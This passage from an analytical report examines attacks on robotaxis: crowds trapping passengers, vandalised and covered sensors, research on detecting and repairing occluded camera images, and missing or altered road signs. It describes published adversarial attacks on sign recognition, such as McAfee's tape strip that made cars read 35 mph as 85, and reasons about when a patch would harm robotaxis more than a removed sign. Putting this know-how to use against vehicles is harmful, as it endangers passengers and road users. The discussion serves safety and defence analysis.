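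Stopping for people had little to do with the losses in Los Angeles, because those cars were already parked, and any parked car can be burned. It matters more when a crowd surrounds a car in traffic. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) reports that late one night in 2025, men climbed on a Waymo in San Francisco's Marina District while a crowd cheered, and that at one point three Waymos had stalled there. The cars were not set on fire, but they could not have driven away from an attempt.

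### Hostility to robotaxis, and other motives

Some of these attacks are a revolt against AI or technology companies, though commentators often treat all of them that way. The Autopian's *Waymo incident that trapped harassed passengers in car is a reminder* compares the attack on Fulop's car with one in 1829, when millworkers who had lost their jobs stoned a steam carriage on its way from London to Bath. The comparison fits Fulop's attacker, who announced his grievance, and several of the people in Chandler. It doesn't fit the men who stopped Amina V., because they wanted her phone number and the car made it easy to keep her there.

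It also does not fit the Chinatown case very well, because the crowd had come out for a holiday and neither the police statement nor Fortune's report mentions any complaint about robotaxis.

The Los Angeles case is harder to classify. Waymo said it did not believe that anyone had intentionally targeted its cars, which "happened to be present during the protests". The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but some evidence supports it. The slogans on the cars were about ICE, people also damaged rental scooters and looted shops, and some of the cars had been finishing trips nearby, according to eWeek's *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests*.

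de Guzman and Sutherland (2025), in *Why Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles*, collect the other explanations. The Wall Street Journal reported that part of the aim was to block traffic, for which any large vehicle would do. Some people on social media described the cars as part of a police surveillance state, and Los Angeles police had in fact obtained a Waymo's footage for a hit-and-run investigation. One activist wrote that there was "no human element to Waymo" and hoped for its downfall. These posts show that some people welcomed the fires, but not that the people who lit them felt the same way.

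Most likely, the protest was about immigration and the robotaxis were easy targets. An empty car has nobody to drive it away, and people can burn it without threatening anyone.

The motives for interference help predict how it will change. Hostility to robotaxis may fade as people get used to them, or grow if many people lose their jobs to AI. Harassment and robbery depend only on the car reliably stopping, whatever the offender thinks of the technology. In late 2024, Gazetteer SF found no report of a robbery or of a violent assault on a robotaxi passenger. The incident with the men on e-bikes in Los Angeles came close to being an exception, since Sorman-Nilsson thought they were thieves.

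### Whether a car should move with a person nearby

A taxi driver in Fulop's situation would probably have driven away. Even a driver who would never hit anyone has some protection, because the person in front of the car can't be sure of that. Robotaxis lack this protection because their caution is public knowledge, so a person can stand in front of one with little fear. Better perception would not help, since the car stops because it has correctly detected the person. To restore the uncertainty, an operator would have to let its cars sometimes move toward people, which might hurt a bystander or someone wrongly taken for an attacker.

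The rule's breadth causes some of the difficulty. Waymo's staff told Fulop that they would not direct the car away if someone was standing nearby, which covers a person at the side of the car as well as one in front. Fulop's attacker moved from window to window, so the road ahead may have been clear for part of the six minutes. A narrower rule would let the car pull away from a person beside it as long as it didn't drive toward anyone.

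This would have risks too, because someone pulling at a door handle can fall under a wheel. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian its software had lost track of. The narrower rule also would not have helped Amina V. or Watson, because people were at the front of the car in both cases.

Moving very slowly is another compromise. Waymo's tool for prompting a stopped car onto the shoulder works at 2 mph, and at that speed a car might edge past someone who is merely being a nuisance. But people walk at about 3 mph, so an attacker could walk alongside and keep punching the windows. To escape, the car would have to accelerate among people on foot, which is dangerous.

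If an injury to a passenger counts the same as an injury to anyone outside, the car should leave when staying is more likely to lead to a serious injury than leaving. No passenger suffered a serious physical injury in the cases of Amina V., Fulop, Watson and Sorman-Nilsson, or in a case described by Gazetteer SF, in which a man waved a knife at a rider's window and then walked off.

With only five cases, even a 45% rate of serious injury would leave a 5% chance of seeing none. The true rate is probably far lower, since newspapers tend to report the more frightening cases. The chance of hurting someone by driving off is even less certain, because none of these cars drove off while people were in the way.

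A crowd makes leaving more dangerous. If a car pulling away had a 5% chance of hitting each of ten people around it, independently of the others, the chance of hitting at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

A crowd may also make staying in the car more dangerous. The Chinatown car had no passenger, but someone waiting inside with the doors locked could have died, and the only other choice would have been to get out among the people with the fireworks.

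Somebody also has to decide that an attack is under way. The car's software may not be able to tell an attacker from a drunk leaning on the hood or a person asking for help. The passenger usually can, but Waymo could hardly let passengers order a car to drive at people, since some would do it by mistake or as a joke. So a remote employee would probably have to decide.

Waymo already has some staff who might take it on. About half of its remote agents work in the United States, including a specially trained team that handles collisions, police and towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Only this team could move a stopped vehicle, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The refusal to move Fulop's car was therefore at least partly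 a policy choice, and a defensible one, because connection delays can make remote driving dangerous.

Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Gazetteer SF that a human driver is also "the captain of the ship", and a computer that can only navigate traffic does not fill that role. Koopman doubts that ordinary call-center workers could take in a scene quickly enough to help, but suggests that a team of highly skilled crisis specialists with full control of the car might do better. Koopman adds that the industry isn't ready for the questions of responsibility this would raise.

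The objection about speed holds in the case of the man with the knife, who was gone in moments, but it is weaker for Fulop and Watson. A specialist who needed a minute to understand what was happening would still have had five minutes left in Fulop's case and nine in Watson's.

Passengers have asked for more modest measures than a crisis team. Fulop wants Waymo to drop its policy of not intervening when a hostile person threatens riders, and planned to avoid the service at night until it does. Watson asked for the car's video of the attack, but Waymo refused, saying the request had no proper legal justification. Police had classified the attack as "malicious mischief", and Barmann writes that they could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

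Sorman-Nilsson felt reassured because the car's cameras were recording the men on e-bikes, but a recording deters nobody if it stays with the company. This weakens one of the better arguments for keeping the car stopped. Waymo could release footage to victims and give passengers a working horn while still keeping the car stopped.

Waymo says that such attacks are rare and that its service makes travel safer overall. It does not appear to have changed its rule in 2026. After the attack on Fulop, SFist noted that Waymo's cars had become somewhat more assertive in ordinary traffic but remained very cautious near pedestrians. In July, after Watson's story came out, Barmann wrote that the company had not done much about the problem.

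### How often attacks happen

Nobody has published a complete count of attacks on robotaxis. Waymo's published safety data cover crashes, and police forces record attacks under general headings such as vandalism, if they record them at all. The day after the Los Angeles fires, the city's police told Mathews they did not know whether anyone had filed a report. Counts also differ between sources. When Chandler police had listed at least 21 attacks, Waymo said "a handful" had merited reporting.

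Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as the year before, so about 20 million over the two years. Pena, KQED, Gazetteer SF and the Times together describe about seven cases from that period in which people blocked, threatened or vandalized a car with passengers inside, or roughly one for every three million rides. Most such incidents never reach a newspaper, though. If only one in a hundred did, the true rate would be about one in 30,000 rides, and a person who took two rides a week would go nearly 300 years between incidents on average. Even at that rate, "rare" seems a fair description for any one passenger, but a company giving 15 million rides a year would have about 500 incidents a year.

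Attacks on cars, with or without passengers, are presumably more common. Waymo's vans were driving a little over 25,000 miles a day in Arizona at the end of 2018. Even if they had driven that far every day for two years, the total would have been about 18 million miles, so the 21 attacks in Chandler work out to at least about one per million miles. At that rate, there would have been about 300 attacks over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower, because the attack rate for test vans in an Arizona suburb is a poor guide to the rate for robotaxis in San Francisco.

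Averages like these also don't show that one person can be responsible for many attacks. Prosecutors charged one person with slashing the tires of 17 Waymos in San Francisco in 2024, according to KQED's *Man charged in 17 Waymo tire slashings was caught by robotaxis' cameras*. Walker Reed Quinn faced charges over four incidents in the same city. The man with the Corolla in Denver accounts for about 30 incidents in roughly ten weeks, during which the national fleet drove perhaps 40 million miles. His incidents alone come to about three for every four million miles, not far below the Chandler rate.

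If a few persistent people cause a large share of the attacks, arresting them could reduce attacks more than changing the software would. Los Angeles police made such an arrest in July 2026, after a man attacked a Waymo in East Hollywood in the early afternoon. A bystander filmed the attack, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

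## Covered, painted and broken sensors

Most people who attack robotaxis target the windows, tires or bodywork. A few have targeted the sensors, which creates a different danger because the car may drive on with a worse view of the street after the attacker leaves.

Robert Moreno and his husband were the couple Waymo advised to stay inside in February 2024. According to Pena, they were a couple of minutes into a night ride through San Francisco in pouring rain when someone tried to cover the car's sensors just as a traffic light turned green. Moreno tapped the support button, and Waymo's staff spoke to the couple. The person walked away minutes later.

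Scott Moura, a transportation researcher at UC Berkeley, told Pena that blocking the sensors is like blindfolding a driver, and that the car then can't move. AI Incident Database's *Incident 853*, which dates the attack to February 3, also describes the sensors as blocked. But the couple said only that the person was trying to cover them, and somebody was standing beside the car the whole time. A Waymo would probably have stayed where it was even with its sensors uncovered, so the case is weak evidence of what covering them does.

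Reports of graffiti on robotaxis that year include even less about the sensors. In the early evening of September 21, 2024, masked people drew on three Waymos in the Mission District and filmed themselves, according to a police statement to Futurism (2024). Around that date, a viral video showed taggers surrounding a car with a man and his dog inside, and Gazetteer SF reported that they used paint pens on the exterior. NBC Bay Area describes a group tagging a car carrying three women from Los Angeles, who called the support line because it would not move. The car eventually drove off, so it presumably still had a usable view. None of these accounts mentions paint on a lens, and neither does the fire department's description, reported by Smart Cities Dive, of the Waymo that a crowd covered in graffiti and burned in Chinatown that February.

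Prosecutors do allege damage to a sensor in the case against Walker Reed Quinn, but in only one of the four incidents. The SF District Attorney gives this sequence, all in 2025:

- On the morning of July 4, Quinn dove onto a Waymo's hood on Howard Street and placed a cone on the dome that holds its roof sensors.
- At 9:09 a.m. on July 29, he damaged the tires and a side mirror of a Waymo near Sixth and Mission streets.
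- Less than half an hour later, he damaged the top sensor and a windshield wiper of another Waymo nearby.
- On August 11, he stomped on the windshield of a Waymo with a passenger inside until it caved in.

The passenger in the last car eventually got out and walked away, according to SFist's *Guy Seen Climbing Atop Waymo and Vandalizing It Charged* (2025). The complaint also alleges that Quinn was out on bail or on a promise to return to court in other felony cases, one of which involved damage to a Waymo. The prosecutors' statement does not describe how badly the sensor was damaged or how either car with an affected sensor behaved afterwards.

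### What a car loses

The July 4 incident differs from the hood conings of 2023 because a cone over the dome can block the main lidar and several cameras at once, while a cone on the hood hides a narrow strip of road from the roof sensors. In a safety report, Waymo (2020) described separate short-range lidars for the area directly around the car, and radar covering all sides. A car with its dome covered could therefore probably still detect a person at its door, but it would lose most of its ability to measure shapes far down the road.

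Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) roughly estimated such losses in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*. They used street scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore to test a published model that merges camera and lidar data into one top-down representation of the surroundings. They simulated blockages by blurring parts of the camera images in the shapes of real lens dirt and deleting lidar points at random. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer that aren't there.

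| Sensors the model uses | Blocked sensor | Score when clear | Score when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | Cameras | 35.6 | 20.9 |
| Lidar only | Lidar | 64.7 | 34.1 |
| Cameras and lidar | Cameras | 68.5 | 65.7 |
| Cameras and lidar | Lidar | 68.5 | 50.1 |

A camera-only model's score fell by about 41% when its lenses were dirty, but the score of a model that also had lidar fell by only 4%. Dirt on several cameras need not disable a car if its other sensors work. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) found that adding lidar and radar to occluded camera images made a model better at outlining vehicles.

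The 4% is not very reassuring, because the benchmark scores objects such as cars, pedestrians and cones, whose shapes lidar can measure, but not traffic lights or signs, for which the cameras have no substitute. Losing the lidar to a cone is also probably worse than the table suggests. Deleting points at random thins the view in every direction, much as fog does, whereas a solid cover removes everything in the directions it blocks.

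Waymo says its newest system has fewer than half as many cameras as the previous one. Each camera has a higher resolution, but a vandal who covers one lens now blocks a larger share of the cameras.

### Cleaning the sensors, and when to stop

Robotaxis need ways to clean their sensors even when nobody attacks them, because droplets, dirt and ice foul the surfaces (Waymo, 2022). Waymo's fifth-generation cars had wipers and nozzles to deal with anything from heavy rain to bird droppings (Waymo, 2020). Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) also lists heating elements, and says the system keeps the sensors clear so that the car can keep serving riders without pulling over.

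Waymo designed its cleaning equipment for weather and grime. A nozzle might wash off fresh egg, like the egg thrown in Denver, but it probably won't remove dried paint, and no wiper can remove a cone or a jacket. A car that can't clear such a blockage has to wait for a crew.

Whether a car with a blocked sensor has to wait where it is depends on how much of its view it has lost. Waymo says in its safety report that the software checks for faults thousands of times a second. Depending on the kind of road, the traffic and the extent of the failure, the car may pull over or simply come to a safe stop. Waymo doesn't publish the thresholds. A reasonable guess is that one dirty camera would barely change how the car drives if other sensors covered most of the same view, while a covered roof dome would end the trip. The cases in between are harder, because the car also needs a good view to pull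 over, particularly toward the curb.

### How a car detects a blocked sensor

All of these responses require the car to detect the blockage, and two Waymo patents describe ways to do it. *Detecting sensor occlusion with compressed image data* (Evans, 2022) uses the file size of a compressed camera image. Uniform areas compress well, so an image from a lens covered with tape makes a much smaller file than an image of a busy street. The method takes little computation, but it should work far better for a fully covered lens than for a partly covered one. A uniform patch of paint over a tenth of the image might shrink the file by roughly a tenth, and file sizes can easily vary more than that from one street to the next.

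*LIDAR occlusion detection methods and systems* (Karplus, Gassend and colleagues, 2024) describes a lidar that scans part of the car's own structure. That part stays in the same place relative to the lidar, so if its reflections change, something may be on the lidar's window. One advantage is that this works while the car is parked. Waymo's cars may not use the methods its engineers have patented, though.

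NVIDIA, which sells chips and software to carmakers, has a neural network that marks which parts of a camera image are fully blocked and which merely have poor visibility. It also reports what fraction of the image is affected. A car could use this information to keep self-driving from starting or to request a cleaning.

A car can also detect a stain on a camera because the stain stays in the same place in the image while the street moves past. But vandals usually strike when a car is stopped and much of the background is still too, so the car may have to drive a little before this clue becomes useful. The car can compare sensors as well. If the lidar detects a van where the camera detects nothing, one of them is probably wrong.

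### Repairing the picture

A car might try to fill in what the paint hides instead of stopping. *REVIVE* (Choudhry and Das, July 2026) tested this idea on frames from BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. It used a program, rather than paint on a real lens, to block out 10% to 30% of each frame. The five patterns were scattered specks like paint splatter, a block in the center like a sticker, a band across the top, a band across the bottom like mud, and a block placed elsewhere.

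The researchers then ran one object detector, YOLOv8l, on 500 pairs of clean and blocked images, 100 for each pattern. They measured recall, the share of objects detected in the clean image that the detector also found in the blocked one. A recall of 1 would mean that the blockage caused no missed detections.

| What the researchers did to the blocked image | Recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.588 |
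| Copied the missing pixels from the clean image | 0.967 |
| Copied them from the clean image shifted by 2 pixels | 0.802 |
| Copied them from the clean image shifted by 20 pixels | 0.595 |
| Filled the gap with LaMa, a network trained to complete pictures | 0.667 |
| Filled the gap with Stable Diffusion, an image generator (400 pairs, without the specks) | 0.339 |

Without repair, the detector lost about 41% of the objects, although the blockage never covered more than 30% of the picture. The location of the damage seems to matter a great deal. In one sample scene, a block in the center cut detections from 14 to 8, while a band across the bottom did not change the count.

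The figure of 0.967 is an upper bound because the researchers repaired the damaged image with the same clean frame they had made it from, which put the original pixels back. A real car could save a picture from just before the attack, but the paint would stay on the lens while the street changed, so the picture would go out of date.

Even a very recent saved picture would line up badly with the current view. Suppose a camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, and the car is going 30 mph. An object 20 meters ahead and 3 meters to the side moves about 4 pixels in the image between frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart. In the study, a shift of 5 pixels lowered recall to 0.665. Software could correct for some of the car's motion, but it could not show a child who stepped out after the picture was taken. Choudhry and Das suggest overlapping cameras or other sensors as a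 more realistic source of the missing information, and robotaxis already use roughly this arrangement.

Filling the hole with generated imagery did worse than leaving it alone. Stable Diffusion produces a plausible picture, which may not match what is actually there. It could show empty road where a pedestrian is standing, or add a car that doesn't exist and make the robotaxi brake for it. On the repaired images, the detector made 566 false detections and 603 correct ones. Each repair also took about 8.6 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels nearly 380 feet.

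Choudhry and Das's full system repairs specks with a smoothing filter and the other four patterns with Stable Diffusion. When the researchers used every repaired image, recall fell to 0.304. They then added a quality gate, which rejects a repair if it loses objects, adds false detections or departs too far from the structure of the clean image. With the gate, recall rose to 0.608.

This doubling is less impressive than it sounds. The gate accepted only about a quarter of the repairs, and the researchers scored the damaged image for the rest. The whole system gained 0.02 over doing nothing. The gate also compared each repair with the clean image, which a car on the street would not have. The guarantee that it never makes detection worse therefore holds only when the clean image is available. A version that works without it has yet to be built.

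The part of the system that recognizes vandalism looks more useful than the part that repairs it. It correctly classified 97% of images as damaged or undamaged, and on an Apple computer, recognizing and outlining the damage took about 17 milliseconds in total. But the researchers trained and tested it on artificial patterns, and wet paint or a translucent smear may be much harder to recognize. At 30 frames a second, a 3% error rate would also produce about one error per second from each camera, so a car would have to combine many frames before acting.

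A further test partly addressed the problem of artificial shapes by transferring 75 outlines of real raindrops and other windshield marks onto clean images. Recall without repair was 0.790, a smaller loss than with the artificial shapes. This was still a simulation, and the whole study used only camera images and one detector, without lidar, radar or a driving car. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often a vandalized robotaxi would miss a pedestrian.

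### When the car doesn't know

When a lens is covered, the software can easily detect that it has no view of part of the street, and the car stops. If the software fails to detect a blockage, it treats the hidden area as empty road, and the car drives on. A small smear can be more dangerous than a jacket over the whole dome because it is harder to detect, even though it hides much less.

The best evidence for this comes from Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which relies on cameras alone and requires an attentive human driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's software for detecting poor camera performance either missed the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In several, Full Self-Driving had also lost track of a vehicle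 ahead or had never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

The agency upgraded its investigation in March 2026, and it was still open that July. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla which reduced-visibility conditions its system cannot recognize. It also requests the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone.

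Glare, fog and airborne dust degraded the camera images in these cases, not vandals. The nine crashes were chosen for investigation, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, but they show that a car can keep driving on degraded images without detecting the problem. A robotaxi with lidar and radar is much more likely to detect the vehicle ahead even when its cameras are degraded, but it has no driver to take over if it misses one.

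On a robotaxi with several kinds of sensor, an undetected smear is probably most dangerous when it hides something that only a camera can read. Waymo's maps reduce this risk for traffic lights by recording where they are, so the software can respond cautiously if the camera finds no light where the map has one. A light's image also moves across the lens as the car approaches, so a small stain may hide it only briefly. The risk is greater with a school bus's flashing lights, because lidar can measure the bus but not the color of its lights, and no map can show where the bus will stop.

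## Defaced, covered and missing road signs

A robotaxi with clean lenses can still miss a stop sign if somebody has stolen it, painted over it or knocked it down. Human drivers had this problem long before driverless cars existed, so road authorities have records of how often signs fail and how quickly crews replace them.

### How common damaged signs are

Thefts often come in bursts. Meyers (2024) reported in *Rise in Road Sign Thefts Creates Public Safety Concern* that thieves had stolen more than 105 road signs in Garrett County, Maryland, in two months, repeatedly taking stop signs, curve markers and hazard warnings. Replacing the 105 signs cost $1,798, or about $17 each, a small sum compared with the harm a missing stop sign can do. In Anderson County, South Carolina, people removed more than 200 signs, and the state's police charged a 21-year-old man and six juveniles, according to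 SLED (2025).

Wind, crashes and ordinary wear also put signs out of use. *Field Investigation of Highway Sign Damage Rates and Inspector Accuracy* (2007) reports that about 2.3% of signs in North Carolina were damaged enough each year to need replacing, based on researchers' rides with sign inspectors. *Development of Sign Management Plan & System for UDOT* reports that 28% of the 1,716 signs researchers measured in Utah in 2011 and 2012 had damage severe enough to make them harder to read. The Utah figure is much higher partly because it counts all accumulated damage, including damage that left a sign usable. About 93% of Utah's signs still met the minimum standard for reflecting headlights, so a sign can be bright enough at night and still be hard to read.

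Plants also hide road signs. In a survey reported by The Independent, 53% of British drivers said that foliage frequently obscured signs on their journeys, though this measures drivers' impressions rather than the number of hidden signs. According to official figures cited by The AA, a British motoring organization, the combined category of hidden signs and overgrown vegetation contributed to more than 1,000 casualties in Great Britain in 2015, including three deaths. The category includes hedges that block the view of the road itself, so hidden signs alone contributed to fewer casualties.

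Cities differ widely in how fast they repair signs. Crews in Anchorage, Alaska, dealt with 51 damaged stop signs in the first half of 2026, taking a little over an hour on average after each report and 199 minutes in the slowest case (Municipality of Anchorage, 2026). New York City DOT averaged 1.6 business days for its most important regulatory signs in early fiscal 2026. St. Louis aims to replace 75% of its critical signs, such as stop and yield signs, within 48 hours. Its best quarterly result was 69.5%, according to City of St. Louis' *Traffic and Lighting Division Data* (2026), although crews usually put up a temporary sign if they have to order a new one.

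San Francisco, where many of the attacks on robotaxis have taken place, replaced 479 stop signs in the last three months of 2025, according to the city's transport agency (SFMTA, 2026). Some of them may have been replaced because they were old. The agency aims to deal with every report of a hazardous traffic sign within 24 hours, according to SFMTA's *Percentage of streets-related customer requests addressed within timeliness standards*. When high winds blew over a stop sign in February 2024, the city closed the case about 20 hours after the report, according to San Francisco 311's *Parking & Traffic Sign Repair at 1–7 Yerba Buena Ave* (2024). Reports that nobody treats as urgent can take much longer. In *Report an issue with a parking or traffic sign*, which covers stop signs, the City and County of San Francisco promises to inspect the sign within five business days and start repairs within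 30 calendar days.

All these repair times start when somebody reports the problem. Nobody usually records how long the sign had been down before that.

### Deaths at junctions with a hidden or fallen stop sign

The clearest deliberate case happened in Ohio in August 2011, when a teenager covered a stop sign with household materials. Jeanne Shea, 81, drove past it and collided with another vehicle. Her sister Mary Spangler, 85, died in the crash, and Shea died about three weeks later. According to KTAR's *Ohio teen gets 4 years in stop-sign prank deaths* (2012), the teenager pleaded guilty to two counts of reckless homicide and received a four-year prison sentence.

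A better-known case from Florida is much less certain. Shortly before midnight on February 7, 1996, three 18-year-olds drove into an intersection in Hillsborough County without stopping, and a semi-truck hit their car and killed them. The stop sign was lying beside the road. Police charged three young housemates, who admitted stealing about 20 signs in the area but denied touching this one. A jury convicted them of manslaughter in 1997. The Los Angeles Times (1997) described the case as probably the first American one of its kind with several deaths.

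The National Registry of Exonerations describes the evidence against that verdict. The day before the crash, one witness saw a semi-truck backing toward the sign and, after lunch, found the sign on the ground. A defense expert thought something had pushed the sign over. A friend of the defendants had testified that the thefts took place the night before the crash, but he later said he had lied under pressure from the prosecutor, who denied threatening him.

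In *Cole v. State* (2001), the Florida District Court of Appeal reversed the manslaughter convictions because of the prosecutor's closing remarks, not because it found the defendants innocent. The judges called it an "extremely close case," and prosecutors then dropped the manslaughter charges. The case is therefore only weak evidence that vandals felled the sign, though it is strong evidence that a fallen stop sign can kill people. Popular accounts still leave out the reversal. Go! Magazine's *Vandalized stop sign* (2014) describes the case as a prank that killed three people and sent three others to prison. The article also gives an average of two deaths a year from vandalized or stolen signs in seven states that keep records. That figure deserves some caution because the article omits the reversal.

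A fallen sign can also lead to deaths within hours. In September 2025, witnesses saw a stop sign standing at 10 p.m. at a rural junction near Traverse City, Michigan. Just after midnight, a Jeep drove through without stopping and another Jeep hit it. Two people died, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Missing, damaged stop sign causes crash that killed 2 in Michigan* (2025). An earlier crash had knocked the sign into a ditch, and nobody had reported it. The county's road commission learned that the sign was down only when dispatchers asked its staff to close the road, the Traverse City Ticker reported. MPR News' *3 people die in Wisconsin crash* (2019) describes a similar collision at a junction where a stop sign had fallen, but investigators had not yet established whether that was a cause.

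### Why bother with a sticker?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) used the stop sign to criticize much of its own field. Dozens of papers had proposed defenses for image-recognition models against changes too small for a person to see. Many presented this as security research, and a common example was an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash.

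Gilmer and colleagues begin with the attacker's goal of causing a crash at a junction, which does not require a small change. The attacker can scratch the sign, cover it with stickers or alter the surroundings, and can choose which junction to attack. A defense that works only against tiny changes would leave all these options open.

Gilmer and colleagues then compare the effort involved. Earlier researchers had made stickers that caused a model to misread a stop sign, but the stickers were plainly visible, took a lot of work and expertise, and might fail on a real car, whose software the attacker has not seen. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues say knocking it over would be "100% successful" in tricking the model. It also works in any light and from any angle, which is hard to achieve with a sticker.

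Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Detectors also miss some normal signs. Gilmer and colleagues argue that designers therefore have to build cars that stay safe when sign detection fails, whether or not anyone attacks them. They conclude that making a model better at resisting tiny changes isn't obviously desirable if it becomes worse at recognizing ordinary signs.

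The repair figures support this last step. Suppose that 2.3% of stop signs become unusable each year, the rate for signs of all kinds in North Carolina, and that each stays that way for two days. At any moment, about one stop sign in 8,000 would be out of use. If there is a stop sign every two miles, which is only a guess, Waymo's cars would meet about 250 unusable ones in the 4 million miles they drive each week. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower, but a company of this size should expect to meet unusable stop signs regularly.

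The "100%" applies to the perception model, not to the chance of a crash. The car may still stop because of its map or cross traffic, but that is equally true when a sticker hides the sign, so it doesn't give the sticker an advantage in the comparison.

### How long the sign stays altered

The argument's main weakness concerns how long an attack lasts. Gilmer and colleagues themselves mention that an attack that is harder to spot may go undetected for longer and be easier for the attacker to deny. A missing stop sign endangers human drivers, who can report it, whereas people can still read a sign with an adversarial patch, and many would take the patch for an ordinary sticker or graffiti.

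A simple calculation shows how much this could matter to someone who wants to harm only robotaxis. Let $T_m$ be the number of days a missing sign stays missing, and $T_p$ the number of days a patched sign stays up. Let $s$ be the share of approaches on which the patch actually hides the sign from a robotaxi. If the same number of robotaxis approach every day, the patch affects more of them whenever

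$$s > \frac{T_m}{T_p}.$$

If a city replaces a missing sign after two days and a patch survives for 30 days, $s$ has to exceed only 2/30, or about 7%. A rather unreliable patch could therefore do more harm to robotaxis than removing the sign.

The result is different for an attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt. Suppose 20 robotaxis and 500 human-driven cars approach the junction each day. The missing sign would affect 1,040 vehicles in two days, while a patch that fooled every robotaxi for 30 days would affect 600. Many drivers would stop anyway because they knew the junction or were watching for traffic, but the Ohio case shows that some would not. On these numbers, the patch has an advantage only for someone who specifically wants robotaxis to crash, perhaps to discredit the company that runs them.

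People may also be slower to report a missing sign than the argument about time assumes. If the witness in Florida was right about the truck, the sign lay on the ground for about a day and a half before the crash. Other witnesses said it had been down for days. In Michigan, nobody reported the sign in the roughly two hours before two people died. Both junctions were much quieter than a typical San Francisco street, where somebody would probably report a missing stop sign sooner. Still, each day a missing sign goes unreported reduces the advantage of a patch. If the sign in the example above stayed down for ten days, the patch would have to work on a third of approaches to do more harm to robotaxis than the missing sign.

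An alteration also doesn't have to be computed to escape people's notice. A branch in front of a sign doesn't stand out the way a bag over it does, and British drivers say they see obscured signs all the time.

### What a stored map can do

A stored map that includes the stop sign may protect a robotaxi against both methods. If the city has deliberately removed the sign, relying on the map causes a needless stop of only a few seconds, whereas stopping may prevent a fatal crash if somebody stole the sign.

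The map could also help the company find a patch much sooner, even if residents noticed nothing odd about the sign. Whenever a car passes a mapped stop sign that its cameras failed to detect, the software could record the mismatch. If several cars recorded the same mismatch at the same junction, the company would have a strong reason to look at the images and send someone to check. The more reliably a patch worked, the sooner the company would have enough mismatches to investigate. It is unclear whether Waymo or any other operator checks for missing signs this way, but a company that keeps detailed maps up to date has good reasons to do so.

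A map also lets the car cross-check the signs it detects. If the map lists a limit of 35 mph and the camera reads 85, the software can keep to the lower figure until a person has checked. This would have helped some older cars that relied on their cameras to read speed limits.

### A strip of tape and a flying projector

Researchers have fooled production cars with crude alterations to road signs, though the best-known tests are several years old and involved driver-assistance systems, not robotaxis. In 2020, the computer-security company McAfee published tests on two Teslas built in 2016. Each had a camera system from Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to many carmakers.

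McAfee's researchers began with stickers they had computed to attack their own models. The stickers also worked on the Teslas almost immediately, and the cars displayed a 35 mph limit as 85. The researchers then removed stickers to find out when the attack would stop working. It still worked when only one short strip of black tape on the 3 remained.

The misreading could also change the car's speed, because an early version of Tesla's cruise control could take its set speed from the sign. In the test, the car began to accelerate toward 85 mph, and the researchers braked well before it got there. The car sped up only if the driver had switched the system on in a particular way.

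The computed stickers helped find the weakness, but once it was found, anyone could have exploited it with tape. This is good evidence for Gilmer and colleagues' view that attackers have easier options. It also complicates the idea that only a computed pattern can mislead machines without alarming people. McAfee reported that many people who saw the taped sign didn't realize anyone had altered it. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, disputed that this was an adversarial attack, because the tape might have fooled human drivers too, according to Digital Trends. But a driver who misread the number would probably ignore it, since 85 mph is an implausible limit on most 35 mph roads, whereas the 2016 cars apparently didn't check whether the limit was plausible.

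The tape did not fool a 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera, although McAfee described its testing as very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and its newest cars at the time of McAfee's report did not appear to read speed signs at all. The result therefore can't be used to predict how a current Tesla would respond to a taped sign, and it is even less informative about a Waymo.

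Instead of altering real signs, a team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used a drone carrying a small projector to show fake ones to a moving car (*MobilBye*, 2019). The car's Mobileye unit detected them as real signs. This appearing attack needed no access to the unit's software, but it required a drone. A person who only wants to show a car a false speed limit could put up a false sign instead.

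TechCentral reported in 2020 that a McAfee researcher thought it "quite improbable" that attackers would try such tricks before truly autonomous vehicles existed. Thousands of robotaxis now carry passengers on American streets, but there is still no well-documented case of someone altering a road sign to mislead one.

### Temporary signs that robotaxis passed

The documented sign-related errors of 2025 and 2026 all involve temporary signs that nobody had tampered with. The school-bus recall of December 2025 began with an incident on September 22, when a Waymo slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, which serves as a temporary stop sign. According to NHTSA, Waymo found the incident through its own monitoring.

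Freeway closures caused a longer series of errors. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a construction zone. Five more Waymos did the same on April 19, and the company's safety committee began reviewing the six cases the next day, according to NHTSA. Together with the seven cars that drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, these made 13 cases, none involving a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

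The Phoenix cases are more relevant here than the Bay Area ones, in which the cars made a planning error. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the cars in Phoenix failed to recognize genuine closure signs, the kind of error a patch is meant to cause.

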